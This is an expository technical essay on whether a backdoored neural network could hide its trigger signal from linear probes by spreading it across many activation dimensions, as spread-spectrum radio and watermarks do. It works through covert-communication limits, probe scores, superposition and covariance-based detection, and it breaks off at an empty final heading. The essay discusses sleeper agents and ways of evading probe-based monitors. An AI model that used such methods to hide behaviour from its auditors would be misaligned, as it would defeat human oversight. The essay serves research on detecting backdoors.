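# Could a model hide a backdoor from probes in a spread-spectrum signal?

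## Backdoors, probes and spread-spectrum signals

A backdoor, or trojan, is a behaviour planted in a neural network that appears only under a particular condition, called the trigger. On all other inputs the model acts like a clean one, so ordinary testing usually misses the backdoor. Auditors, who inspect models for hidden behaviour, therefore also look at the numbers a network computes on the way to its answer. A common tool is the probe, a small classifier that predicts one property from those numbers.

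Between the two world wars, radio engineers worked out how to hide a transmission by spreading it so thinly over a wide band that a listener without the right code picks up only noise. A large network has enough room to try something similar, with thousands of dimensions at each layer and billions of weights. A backdoor might be faint in every dimension yet strong enough in total to work. Whether this is possible depends on the signal's intended reader and on what the auditor has available.

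### Backdoors, sleeper agents and covert goals

Suppose an image classifier reads road signs correctly, except that it mistakes a stop sign for a speed-limit sign whenever the stop sign has a small yellow sticker on it. The misreading is the backdoor and the sticker is the trigger. Triggers can also be much less visible, such as a date, a topic of conversation or a turn of phrase.

A sleeper agent is a language model with a backdoor that behaves well through training and testing, then turns harmful when its trigger appears. The usual example is a coding assistant that writes secure code when its prompt gives the year as 2023 but inserts security holes when the year is 2024.

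A covert goal is an aim that a model pursues without disclosing it, and it needs no trigger. An assistant might steer every customer towards one supplier and deny having any preference. Text alone may not show whether such a denial is honest. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) studied two models that both deny having the same hidden goal, though only one has it. Any evidence of which model is lying would have to come from inside the models.

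### Activations and linear probes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers called activations for each token, up to a few thousand in many models. We can treat this list as a vector, an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. A direction in that space is a particular mixture of the numbers.

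Much of the field assumes that directions in activation space carry meaning. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a feature is a property of the input, such as being in French, and each feature has its own direction. The activation vector is the sum of these directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present.

A linear probe looks for one such direction. It multiplies each activation by its own weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. The score is *w*·*x* + *b*, where *x* is the activation vector, *w* the probe's direction and *b* the constant. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to find *w*. Researchers collect texts with yes-or-no labels, run them through the model, save the activations at a layer near the middle, and adjust *w* and *b* until the scores best fit the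 labels. In use, the probe raises an alarm when the score is above a chosen threshold. Running it takes very little extra computation because the model has already computed the activations. Google has put probes from this line of work into Gemini to catch requests for help with cyber attacks.

A cruder method, which needs no fitting, is to average the activations over each of two classes of text and subtract one average from the other. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) used it to find a direction separating test situations from real use. The experiment used 480 probes, one for each combination of 80 layers and six datasets, and compared them with random directions with matching statistics. This control matters because anyone who tries hundreds of directions will find a few that separate almost anything. Both methods also need labeled examples of what they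 are meant to find.

The standard score for a probe is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that the probe scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one, counting a tie as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On the two models with the identical denials, the best probe that Hollinsworth and colleagues trained reached 0.995. At a fixed threshold, it caught 94% of the lies and flagged 3% of the honest denials. The share of harmless cases flagged, here 3%, is called the false positive rate.

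A probe can have a high AUROC and still be useless as an alarm. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tests a probe that predicts whether an agent, a model that acts through software tools, will obey malicious instructions planted in a tool's output. The probe's AUROC was 0.922, but with the threshold set for false alarms on 5% of tasks, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed. The sample is small, slightly under the minimum Gao had fixed in advance, but the problem is general. AUROC averages over all pairs of cases, whereas the threshold for a low false-alarm rate depends only on the few harmless cases that score highest. False alarms also accumulate over repeated checks. At a rate of 5% per check, ten independent checks on one harmless task give a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, and an auditor scanning a large model for one rare behaviour makes far more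 than ten checks.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), places a successful probe near the bottom of its scale of evidence, because it shows only that a property can be read from the activations. Showing that the network uses the property takes an intervention that changes the feature and measures the effect on behaviour. A failed probe shows even less. An earlier team had found probes ineffective against hidden goals, but Hollinsworth and colleagues later succeeded in the same setting with more training data and more flexible probes, so the signal had been readable all along.

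### Superposition

A space of *d* dimensions has room for only *d* directions at right angles to one another, but networks seem to need more. The model in a chatbot has to represent more than fifty thousand tokens, as well as abstract concepts, in at most a few thousand dimensions (*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, 2025). In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are nearly at right angles.

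*Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) cites the mathematical result that the number of nearly perpendicular directions in a space grows exponentially with its dimension. Directions chosen at random are usually nearly perpendicular, because the typical overlap between two of them shrinks as one over the square root of the dimension. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) relies on this to build artificial test data. At 4,096 dimensions, the typical overlap is about 0.016, where 0 means a right angle and 1 means the same direction.

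When a network stores more features than it has dimensions, reading one feature also picks up a little of every other active feature. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was active only rarely, it kept all five and arranged their directions like the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions in this arrangement overlap by about 0.31, so a feature at full strength causes a faint false reading of its neighbours. The network could remove such readings at the output, because its last step sets negative values to zero. Rare activity limits the remaining interference, because two features are seldom active at the same time.

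That is a toy example, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still classes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Real features are also less evenly scattered than random directions would be. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* found that features with related meanings overlap in meaningful ways. For an auditor looking for a faint signal, noise is everything the auditor cannot account for, and in a network most of it is other features. Because this noise has structure, an auditor can reduce it by modeling that structure better.

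### Spread spectrum, CDMA and watermarks

In direct-sequence spread spectrum, the sender multiplies each bit of a message by a code, a long, random-looking string of +1s and −1s called chips. Because each bit is sent as many short chips, the signal occupies a much wider band and its power at any one frequency drops, often below the noise. The receiver multiplies what arrives by the same code and adds up the result. Chips that match the code all add in the same direction, while noise largely cancels. Correlating the data with a known code in this way is called matched filtering. It improves the signal-to-noise ratio by an amount called the processing gain, which grows with the length of the code.

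Satellite navigation works this way. In *Principle and performance of GPS receivers*, Tiberius (2010) reports that the civilian signal has about one-eightieth of the power of the noise at the antenna and can't be seen in a plot of the raw recording. After the receiver applies the satellite's code and narrows the band from 2 million hertz to 50, the signal has about 490 times the power of the noise. The signal-to-noise ratio rises by a factor of 40,000, which is the ratio of the two bandwidths.

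Code-division multiple access (CDMA), the basis of third-generation mobile phones, lets many senders use one band at once by giving each its own code. In a four-chip example, Anna's code is (+1, +1, −1, −1) and Ben's is (+1, −1, +1, −1). Anna sends a 1 by transmitting her code unchanged, and Ben sends a 0 by transmitting his with the signs flipped. The two signals add up to (0, +2, −2, 0). A receiver multiplies this sum by Anna's code chip by chip and adds the results to get +4, which means she sent a 1. Doing the same with Ben's code gives −4, which means he sent a 0. A third code that nobody is using, (+1, −1, −1, +1), gives exactly zero.

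These codes are at right angles to each other, so there can only be as many of them as there are chips. CDMA can fit in more users by giving them codes that overlap slightly with the existing ones, as *Quantum multiplexing with optical coherent states* (2009) explains, but everyone's reception gets a bit worse. A system that assigns separate frequencies has to turn new users away once the band is full. CDMA's use of overlapping codes is close to superposition, with users in place of features and codes in place of directions.

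Spread spectrum can be used to share a band or to hide a signal in it. Phone networks share the band, so they can publish their codes. A hidden signal needs a secret code, because even a faint signal is easy to find if its code is public. *Hiding Information in Noise* (Bash, Goeckel and colleagues, 2015) describes a sender and receiver who agree on the code beforehand and keep it from the warden who is listening for them.

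In the 1990s researchers applied the method to watermarks, hidden marks that identify the owner of a picture or recording, with the recording in place of the radio band. Kirovski and Malvar (2003), in *Spread-Spectrum Watermarking of Audio Signals*, added a faint string of chips to the loudness of a recording's frequency components. Trained listeners could not tell a marked track from the original, but a detector with the code could find the mark by correlating the code with the recording and comparing the result with a threshold. Two details of that system carry over to networks. First, the music was the noise, and the detector filtered out its smooth, predictable part before correlating. This cut the variance almost fourfold, so the detector needed only about a quarter as much music. Second, someone who took apart a single player containing the code could extract the code and use it to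 strip the mark from the recording.

### Three ways to hide something in a network

The comparison with radio covers at least three situations, which differ in the reader, meaning whatever picks up and uses the hidden signal. Evidence about one situation is often of little use for understanding the others.

A model's weights can carry data that the network itself never uses and that an outside party reads with a spreading code. *TATTOOED* (Pagnotta, Hitaj and colleagues, 2022) used CDMA to mark a model's weights with its owner's message. The mark hardly affected performance, and the owner could still read the whole message after others had changed as much as 99% of the parameters. This is a good demonstration of storage but not of a backdoor, because the message has no effect on what the network does.

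When the signal is a working feature in the activations, an early layer writes a faint pattern across thousands of dimensions and a later layer of the same network reads it and acts on it. The signal has to be strong enough to survive interference from every other active feature. Like the music player, the network contains its own code, in the weights of the layer that reads the signal. A probe pointed in exactly the direction that layer reads would have the same processing gain, so the signal stays hidden only if the auditor doesn't know which direction to try. A later layer may still have one advantage over a linear probe, because networks are not linear. In the smallest case, from Shi and colleagues, two rarely active features share a single dimension. A readout with a cut-off at zero recovers both almost perfectly, while the best linear readout leaves half the variance of each unexplained.

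A backdoor can be a dormant change in the weights that has no noticeable effect until the trigger appears. On ten thousand signs without stickers, the road-sign classifier's activations may all match those of a clean model, in which case even a very sensitive probe would have nothing to detect. This inactivity protects the backdoor, whose signal in the activations could be strong once the sticker appears. The auditor's difficulty is finding the trigger, or noticing the altered weights without it.

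### What the auditor has to work with

"Undetectable" means little without saying to whom. Auditors may have any of the following, and often several together.

| The auditor has | What this allows |
|---|---|
| Queries only | Sending inputs and watching outputs, also known as black-box access. A backdoor shows up only if a trigger is among the inputs. |
| Activations | Training and running probes on any input the auditor can supply. |
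| Weights | Examining the parameters themselves, including which directions later layers read. Together with activations this is white-box access. |
| A clean reference | Comparing the suspect model with a trusted one, or with a set of trusted ones. |
| Labelled triggers | Training a probe on cases where the backdoor is known to be on or off. |

A clean reference model can make a backdoor much easier to detect, because subtracting it removes the noise that the two models share. Bash and colleagues describe detection in steganography, the hiding of messages in innocent-looking files, as a trivial comparison when the original file is available. In *TATTOOED*, the model's owner likewise subtracts a stored copy of the unmarked weights before correlating. An auditor seldom has such an exact copy. If the two models differ by some ordinary further training, a great many weights will differ, and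 the auditor would have to distinguish a planted change from innocent ones.

Labelled triggers help the most, but they require the strongest assumption, which is that the auditor can already switch the backdoor on. That is the hard part, so a probe trained on such examples mainly shows whether the backdoor leaves a readable trace. Its success is weak evidence that anyone would have found the backdoor without those examples. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their probes on 163,016 transcripts, half of them honest and half containing a falsehood, usually one that contradicts something plain from the conversation. The probes still worked on lies about hidden goals. An auditor may therefore be able to use labelled examples of something related to the hidden behaviour, provided the model represents the two in a similar way.

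## How faint a spread signal can be and still be read or noticed

A reader who has the code can pick up a signal far too faint for an auditor without the code to notice. We can calculate the size of this advantage in a simple model, where a sample is a list of *n* numbers. In radio, these might be successive readings of a channel, and in a network, the activations at one layer for one token. Each number contains independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation *s*. To send a signal of size *a*, the sender adds +*a* or −*a* to each number, with the signs set by a code of *n* random +1s and −1s.

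We use the same example for every detector, with 4,096 coordinates and a signal of *a* = 0.05*s*. The signal in each coordinate is therefore a twentieth of the typical noise. Because power is proportional to the square of size, the signal has 0.25% of the noise's power.

### Reading the signal with the code

When the matched filter correlates a sample with the code, the signal contributes +*a* from every coordinate, for a total of *na*. The noise partly cancels, leaving a total with standard deviation *s*√*n*. The ratio of signal to noise is therefore

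*na* / (*s*√*n*) = *a*√*n* / *s*.

In the example, √*n* is 64, so the signal reaches the reader at 0.05 × 64 = 3.2 standard deviations. In power, the signal-to-noise ratio rises from 0.0025 to 10.24, a processing gain of 4,096, which is the length of the code.

If a signal is always present and its sign carries one bit, a reader working at 3.2 standard deviations gets the bit wrong about once in 1,450 samples. Deciding whether a signal is present is harder. The reader catches 81% of signals with the threshold set for false alarms on 1% of empty samples, and 54% with it set for 0.1%.

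The ratio grows with √*n*, so a sender with four times as many coordinates can halve the amplitude without making the signal harder to read. With a million coordinates, an amplitude of 0.0032*s* gives the same 3.2 standard deviations.

An approximate code also works, with a ratio proportional to its overlap with the true code. An overlap of 0.5 halves the ratio to 1.6. A random code typically has an overlap of about 1/64, which reduces the ratio to 0.05, no better than looking at a single coordinate. An auditor therefore gains almost nothing by guessing codes, but could gain a lot from any method that finds roughly the right direction.

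### Noticing extra power without the code

Without the code, an auditor can still check whether a sample has more power than it should. The energy detector squares every number and adds up the squares, which removes the signs and with them any need for the code. Noise alone gives an average total of *ns*², and the total varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of *s*²√(2*n*). The signal raises the average by *na*². In standard deviations, the shift is

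*na*² / (*s*²√(2*n*)) = (*a*²/*s*²) × √(*n*/2).

For the example, this is 0.0025 × 45.3, or 0.11. Ranking samples by total power would give an AUROC of 0.53, compared with 0.99 for the matched filter.

The energy detector's ratio is the square of the matched filter's, divided by √(2*n*). If the sender always chooses the amplitude that gives the reader 3.2 standard deviations, the energy detector gets 1.1 standard deviations with 40 coordinates, 0.11 with 4,096, and 0.007 with a million. Spreading the signal over more coordinates therefore makes it steadily harder to detect this way, while the reader can still read it as well as before.

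No test could do much better than the energy detector on a single sample. In *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012) bound how well any test can do, whatever its computing power, when the observer knows everything about the method except the code. Their measure is the probability of a false alarm plus the probability of a miss, which is 1 for a coin flip and 0 for a perfect test. For a random code of +1s and −1s, this sum can't fall below 1 by more than (*a*²/2*s*²) × √(*n*/2), which is 0.057 in the example, so even the best test has a sum of at least 0.94. The energy detector already reaches about 0.955.

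A signal that is almost perfectly hidden in one sample becomes obvious over many, as long as the auditor knows how much power the noise alone would have. Over *N* samples that all carry a signal, the total shift grows in proportion to *N* and the random variation only with √*N*, so the energy detector's shift of 0.11 standard deviations becomes 0.11 × √*N*. That is about 3 standard deviations for 700 samples and 11 for 10,000. This works even if the sender uses a new code for every sample, because the detector doesn't use the code.

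### The square-root law

Bash, Goeckel and Towsley turned this trade-off into a general limit, now known as the square-root law. Their sender transmits to a receiver over one noisy channel while a warden listens over another. In *n* uses of the channel, the sender can hide a number of bits proportional to √*n*. The receiver can decode them with as few errors as desired, and the sum of the warden's two error probabilities stays as close to 1 as the sender likes. If the number of bits grows faster than √*n*, then as *n* grows, either the warden almost certainly detects the transmission or the receiver can't decode it reliably.

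To escape the energy detector, the sender must keep its total power within the random fluctuation in the total power of pure noise, which grows in proportion to √*n* over *n* uses. The average power per use must therefore shrink as 1/√*n*. At such low power, the number of bits a receiver can decode is proportional to the total power, so the rate in bits per use also falls towards zero.

If the sender in the example hides one bit in each of 10,000 samples, the transmission registers at 11 standard deviations on the energy detector. To keep that reading at 0.11 over the whole run, the sender has to cut the amplitude tenfold, to 0.005*s*. The reader then gets only 0.32 standard deviations from each sample and has to combine 100 samples per bit to get back to 3.2. The run therefore carries 100 bits, the square root of the number of samples.

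The law assumes that the noise on both channels is Gaussian and independent from one use to the next. It also assumes that the sender and receiver share a secret that the warden doesn't have, and that the warden knows the rest of the method, including the signal's power. In the simplest scheme, the secret is a random string with one bit for every use of the channel, and the sender must never use it twice. Bash and colleagues also give a scheme with a shorter secret, of about √*n* log *n* bits. A survey by Yan, Zhou and colleagues (2019), *Low Probability of Detection Communication*, reports later results for digital channels, where the secret needs only about √*n* bits, or isn't needed when the receiver's channel is better than the warden's.

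Hiding a signal also requires noise on the warden's channel. The signal power that a sender can hide is proportional to the power of that noise, so it falls to zero when the noise does. A warden on a noiseless channel knows exactly what they would receive if nobody were transmitting, so they can detect any transmission. An auditor who can subtract an exact copy of the clean original is in much the same position.

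*Covert Communication Over Additive-Noise Channels* (Bouette, Luzzi and Wang, 2024) extends the square-root law to many kinds of non-Gaussian noise. The number of hidden bits still grows with √*n*, but the constant multiplying it depends on the noise distribution. Hidden communication is impossible if the noise is uniform, meaning that every value in a fixed range is equally likely and no value outside it occurs. A signal added to such noise sometimes pushes a reading out of the range, which noise alone never does.

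In practice an observer can often predict part of the noise and remove it. *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information* (Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues, 2026) analyzes an observer, called the warden, that has every piece of information it could physically obtain, such as timing, calibration data and the format of public transmissions on the same channel. The warden subtracts its best estimate of the public part of what it receives, then tests what remains. The square-root law still holds, but the number of hidden bits is proportional to the noise variance left after the subtraction.

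Suppose an auditor of the 4,096-coordinate example can predict 90% of the noise variance, and subtracting the prediction leaves the signal intact. The energy detector then gets 1.1 standard deviations from a single sample instead of 0.11, so it needs about seven samples instead of 700 to reach 3 standard deviations.

### When the noise level is uncertain

The energy detector reaches 11 standard deviations with 10,000 samples only if the auditor knows the noise power almost exactly, because it can't distinguish a hidden signal from slightly louder noise. In the example, the signal raises the total power by 0.25%. If the auditor's estimate of the noise variance could be off by that much, noise alone could explain the increase.

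With 10,000 samples, the auditor can measure the total power to within about 0.02%, which is precise enough to show a rise of 0.25%, but has no baseline to compare it with. If the signal is present in every sample, the suspect data can't supply that baseline, however much of it the auditor collects, because all of it includes the extra power.

Tandra and Sahai (2008) worked out the consequences for radio in *SNR Walls for Signal Detection*, assuming that the noise variance is known only to within a factor *ρ* in either direction. The energy detector then cannot detect a signal whose power, relative to the noise, is below *ρ* − 1/*ρ*, however long it runs. This is because weak noise plus the signal can have the same total power as strong noise alone, and both noise levels are within the range of uncertainty. They called this limit an SNR (signal-to-noise ratio) wall.

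With an uncertainty of one decibel, or about 26% in power, the wall is at 0.46, so the detector misses any signal with less than about half the power of the noise. The signal in the example has 0.0025 times the power of the noise. The wall is below that only if the auditor knows the noise variance to within 0.125% either way.

A sender can hide more than the square-root law allows when the warden is uncertain about the noise. In *Hiding Information in Noise*, Bash and colleagues describe channels whose noise power fluctuates at random. The sender can hide a number of bits proportional to *n* itself, even if the fluctuations have a known upper limit, because the warden has no constant baseline. Yan and colleagues describe results in which a friendly jammer or the receiver creates this uncertainty deliberately by transmitting artificial noise at varying power. Ahmadi and colleagues' version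 of the law doesn't cover these cases, because it requires the warden to know the variance of whatever is left after subtraction.

An auditor can estimate the noise level from clean samples, if there are any and their noise has the same power. If the sender keeps using one code, the auditor can instead compare the data's variance in different directions, because the signal increases it in one of them. This test doesn't require knowing the absolute noise level.

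### Finding a code that the sender reuses

Suppose the signal uses the same code in every sample, with its sign flipped at random so that it averages out to zero. The signal then shifts each sample one way or the other along the same line. The samples have variance *s*² + *na*² along the direction of the code and *s*² in every direction at right angles to it. The ratio of the extra variance to the noise variance is *na*²/*s*², which is the square of the matched filter's ratio and equals 10.24 in the example.

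In the covariance test, the auditor looks for the direction in which the data vary most. The auditor computes the covariance matrix, a table of how each pair of coordinates varies together. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue gives the direction, and the eigenvalue is the variance along it. This is the first step of principal component analysis, a standard way to summarize data, and the auditor can do it without knowing the code.

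The difficulty is that a limited number of samples always looks stretched in some direction by chance. For *N* samples of pure noise, the largest apparent variance is close to *s*²(1 + √(*n*/*N*))². With 4,096 coordinates and 10,000 samples that is 2.69*s*², although the true variance is *s*² in every direction. A code stands out from this only if its variance ratio exceeds

√(*n*/*N*).

Below that value, the largest eigenvalue is the same as for pure noise. The value is called the Baik–Ben Arous–Péché threshold. In *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2008) proved that this threshold holds for complex-valued Gaussian data in which all but a few directions have equal variance, and conjectured that it also holds for real-valued data. Sakuma and Valeau (2026) give the modern form, which covers real data, in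 *Fluctuations of sample eigenvalues in a spiked covariance model with Haar-rotated spikes*. They also note that the threshold falls toward zero when samples far outnumber coordinates, so any fixed, repeated signal becomes visible with enough samples.

With 10,000 samples, the threshold in the example is 0.64, and the signal's ratio of 10.24 is 16 times that. The largest eigenvalue is about 11.7*s*², far above the 2.69*s*² expected from noise alone. With as few as 40 samples, the signal would still be just over the threshold.

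The test gives the auditor an estimate of the code as well as an alarm. *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) gives the standard formula for the overlap between the top eigenvector and the true direction. If *r* is the variance ratio and *g* is *n*/*N*, the squared overlap is (1 − *g*/*r*²) / (1 + *g*/*r*). The auditor can use the estimated code in a matched filter, whose strength is the reader's 3.2 standard deviations multiplied by the overlap.

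| Samples | Threshold for the variance ratio | Overlap of estimated and true code | Auditor's matched filter, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.4 | 0.35 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 0.83 | 2.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.64 | 0.98 | 3.1 |

The formulas behind these values are exact only in the limit of many coordinates and samples, so the first row is the least accurate. With 10,000 samples, the auditor reads the signal almost as well as the intended reader does.

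There may be no better test for signals below the threshold. *Optimality and Sub-optimality of PCA I* (2018) shows that the covariance threshold is optimal if the code is equally likely to point in any direction. In that case, according to *Sparse PCA* (2024), nobody can reliably detect a signal below the threshold or estimate its direction better than chance. Codes with known structure can be easier to find. If most of a code's entries are zero, for example, detection below the threshold may be possible in principle, though *Optimality and Sub-optimality of PCA for Spiked Random Matrices and Synchronization* (2016) reports a conjecture that no efficient algorithm can do it.

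Watermarking researchers encountered the danger of reused codes early, because an owner may want to mark thousands of pictures or songs with one code. *Secure Spread Spectrum Watermarking for Multimedia* (Cox, Kilian, Leighton and Shamoon, 1997) popularized the spread-spectrum watermark. Its method adds a code of random numbers to a picture's strongest frequency components. In one test, the researchers marked five copies of a picture, each with a different code, and averaged the copies. The detector still found all five marks, though each was weaker.

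An attacker with many different pictures that all carry the same code is much better off. The pictures act as noise, and averaging more of them reduces that noise while the code remains.

In *Watermarking Security* (2005), Cayre, Furon and Fontaine proposed measuring a watermark's security by how many marked works an attacker needs to estimate the code. That number depends on what else the attacker has. Someone who also has the unmarked originals can subtract them, leaving the code with its sign flipped in some works. Someone who knows the hidden messages can undo the sign flips and then average the works. An attacker with only the marked works can use principal component analysis to find the directions that the marks occupy, then a related method to separate the codes if there are several. That attacker can't determine each code's sign, because a code and its negative produce the same data.

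Flipping the signs at random gives little protection, as the 4,096-coordinate example shows. With 100 samples, an attacker who knows the signs gets an overlap of 0.45 by averaging, while one who doesn't know them gets 0.35. With 10,000 samples, both get 0.98.

Comesaña, Pérez-Freire and Pérez-González (2005) reached a similar conclusion with a different method in *Fundamentals of Data Hiding Security and Their Application to Spread-Spectrum Analysis*. They measured how much information marked works reveal about the secret code, using mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Each additional marked work the attacker sees reveals more about the code. An attacker with enough recordings that share one code, as in Kirovski and Malvar's audio system, could therefore work out the code without taking a player apart.

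The defence is to change the code each time, which is why Bash, Goeckel and Towsley require a secret that is never reused. Yan and colleagues similarly report that when a message passes through a chain of relays, giving each relay its own independent key works better than sharing one. The reader must then know which code each sample uses. But a network layer that always reads the same direction reuses its code on every input.

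### Signals that are seldom present

The covariance test finds the example's signal so easily because every sample contains it. A backdoor's signal might appear only when the trigger does. If a fraction *p* of the samples carry the signal, the extra variance along the code shrinks to *p* times its former value. The condition for detection becomes *p* × *na*²/*s*² > √(*n*/*N*), so the number of samples required is

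*N* > *n* / (*p* × *na*²/*s*²)².

If a signal is present in one sample in 1,000, the variance ratio drops from 10.24 to 0.01024, and the auditor needs about 39 million samples. About 39,000 of those contain the signal, but an auditor who could pick them out would need only about 40. The auditor needs the rest to overcome the noise in samples without the signal.

The number of samples required grows with the square of the signal's rarity, reaching 3.9 billion when the signal is in one sample in 10,000. The energy detector's requirement grows in the same way. For a signal in one sample in 1,000, it needs about 700 million samples to reach 3 standard deviations, and the auditor would have to know the noise variance to within 0.00025%.

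Variance, however, is a poor measure of a rare signal. If the auditor already has the code and plots the matched filter's output for every sample, the signal raises the variance of the plot by only 1%. But it puts a few samples 3.2 standard deviations from the centre, where there would otherwise be very few, and makes outputs beyond four standard deviations about four times as common. Tests of higher moments, which are averages of third, fourth or higher powers, give more weight to these extreme values, so they may detect rare signals better than the covariance test does.

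An observer still has to find the direction. *Learning from higher-order correlations, efficiently* (Székely, Bardone and colleagues, 2023) studied data whose variance is the same in every direction, so the covariance test can't tell it from noise, but whose distribution has a different shape in one hidden direction. With unlimited computing power, an observer can distinguish such data from pure noise using a number of samples proportional to the number of coordinates. In small cases, a search through every possible code of +1s and −1s supported this, with the success rate rising steeply at about that number of samples. But the number of codes doubles with each added coordinate, so such a search is infeasible at 4,096 coordinates.

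For a wide class of methods that run in feasible time, the required number of samples instead grows with the square of the number of coordinates. This part of the result depends on an unproved conjecture about what fast algorithms can do, which has held up on many test problems. Székely and colleagues trained neural networks that learned the task with roughly the squared number of samples, while a simpler method with fixed features did no better than guessing. For 4,096 coordinates, the square is about 17 million. That figure isn't directly comparable to the covariance test's 39 million, because the actual number also depends on how strongly the signal distorts the distribution, and a rare signal distorts it only slightly.

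These figures for the covariance test also assume that the noise is equally strong in every direction. If it isn't, but the auditor knows its covariance matrix, rescaling the data makes the noise uniform and the test works as before. If the auditor doesn't know the matrix, a direction with extra variance may just be one in which the noise is strong. Verzelen and Arias-Castro (2014), in *Detection and Feature Selection in Sparse Mixture Models*, worked out how much harder this makes detection. They studied how an observer can tell whether data come from one Gaussian group or from two with different averages. A code sent with random signs produces two such groups.

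When the noise covariance is known and the difference between the groups is spread over most of the coordinates, the test based on the largest eigenvalue is close to the best possible, and detecting a signal with half the power takes four times as many samples. When the covariance is unknown and the two groups are equally common, it takes sixteen times as many, provided the samples far outnumber the coordinates. Verzelen and Arias-Castro describe the problem as extremely hard when there are fewer samples.

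The best tests for the unknown case also need a lot of computation even for moderate numbers of coordinates, and Verzelen and Arias-Castro conjecture that no fast test can match them. They left out the closely related case where one group is very rare to keep their presentation simple, so the factor of sixteen may not carry over to a signal that appears in one sample in 1,000.

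## Detection theory applied to a network's activations

The radio calculations apply only partly to a network. An auditor with white-box access sees every activation exactly, the mechanism that reads the signal is usually part of the same network, and a probe can learn the code from examples. These differences all help the auditor, and together they suggest that a trained probe can find anything the network can read. However, that argument depends on several conditions, some of which backdoors are likely to violate.

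### Noise and codes inside a network

Two radio recordings of the same broadcast differ because the noise is random. A model's activations are the same apart from rounding each time it runs the same text, so only interference from other features can hide a faint one. An auditor can remove much of this interference by running two prompts that differ by one word and subtracting one activation vector from the other, because the prompts share many active features.

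*The Ball and the Box* (2026) gives the typical size of this interference. If *k* features are active in *d* dimensions, a readout picks up interference of about √(*k*/*d*), on a scale where an ordinary feature has strength 1. With 40 active features and 4,096 dimensions, that is 0.1. The signal in the 4,096-coordinate example reaches its reader at 3.2 standard deviations, so with interference of 0.1 it would be a feature of strength 0.32.

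An ordinary feature of strength 1, spread evenly over 4,096 neurons, adds 1/64 to each. That is 0.16 standard deviations of the interference on a single neuron, so an auditor who inspects neurons one at a time would miss ordinary features as well as hidden ones.

A linear probe combines all the coordinates, so spreading a feature over them doesn't hide it. The idea of spreading also hardly applies in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer of a transformer adds its output. Elhage and colleagues point out that someone could transform its coordinates at random, undo the change in the weights that follow, and have a model that behaves identically. A direction spread over thousands of coordinates in one version could lie along a single coordinate in the other.

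The auditor also has the code, because the layer that reads the signal stores the code in its weights. If that layer has 16,384 neurons, their input weights give 16,384 candidate directions, whereas a warden guessing a radio code of 4,096 signs has 2<sup>4096</sup> possibilities.

Picking out the suspicious direction is harder, partly because superposition also makes the weights difficult to interpret. Shi and colleagues describe work in which Olah and colleagues measured the connection between two features by reading a weight matrix along both directions. This measurement mixes the connection the network uses with accidental overlaps from other features. For one feature in a small language model, the real and accidental connections were similar in size, so no cut-off could separate them. Olah and colleagues reported low confidence in this finding.

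A layer can also write a feature in one direction while a later layer reads it in another. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) constructs an arrangement in which the two directions are nearly at right angles for every feature. An auditor who found the written direction would then have to correct for the other features to work out the code. But the arrangement may be conspicuous because it requires unusually long vectors. For an overlap of 0.01, at least one of the two vectors must be about ten times its normal length.

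### How much interference a network can tolerate

A network can't always use a feature that is readable from its activations. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) considers features for which a flat boundary separates the inputs that have the feature from those that don't, however small the gap between the two groups. It proves that, for some pairs of these features, no single layer can produce an output from which a linear readout could tell whether both are present. The paper therefore uses a stricter standard, which requires the readout to be within a fixed error of the right answer, 0 or 1, on every input.

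This difference favours the auditor, because a probe needs only the boundary, while a backdoor that combines its trigger with other conditions may also need a wide gap.

Networks can compute a great deal even under the stricter standard. Hänni and colleagues' main example is a network that computes, for every pair of *m* features, whether both are present. The obvious method uses one neuron for each of the roughly *m*²/2 pairs. In their network, each neuron takes input from a random subset of the features and responds when at least two are active. To read one pair, they average all the neurons that take input from both of its features. Other active features also activate some of these neurons, but if few features are active at once, the average stays close to the right answer. Even when the inputs are themselves in superposition, the number of neurons grows only about as fast as √*m*.

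The errors accumulate when one such layer feeds another. To compute over many layers, Hänni and colleagues add correction layers that round the values to remove interference. The rounding would also erase a hidden signal no larger than the interference, so their networks could not carry such a faint signal through many layers. A transformer might, because anything a layer writes to the residual stream stays there until a later layer cancels it.

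A large network has plenty of room for a hidden computation. Shi and colleagues report a limit that Adler and Shavit derived for networks of fixed depth and numerical precision. A network general enough to compute any function in a certain family can compute at most about *d*²/log *d* features at width *d*. Ignoring constant factors, the limit is over a million features at a width of 4,096, and a backdoor might need only a few.

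Ordinary training may not produce this kind of computation. *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) trained small networks to compute 100 simple functions with 50 neurons. With the usual squared error, a network learned half the functions perfectly and ignored the rest. When training instead penalized the fourth power of the error, which gives more weight to large errors, the network learned all 100 about equally well by sharing neurons. Someone planting a backdoor can choose the training method, so the failure under squared error is more relevant to accidental hiding than to deliberate hiding.

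### The parity argument

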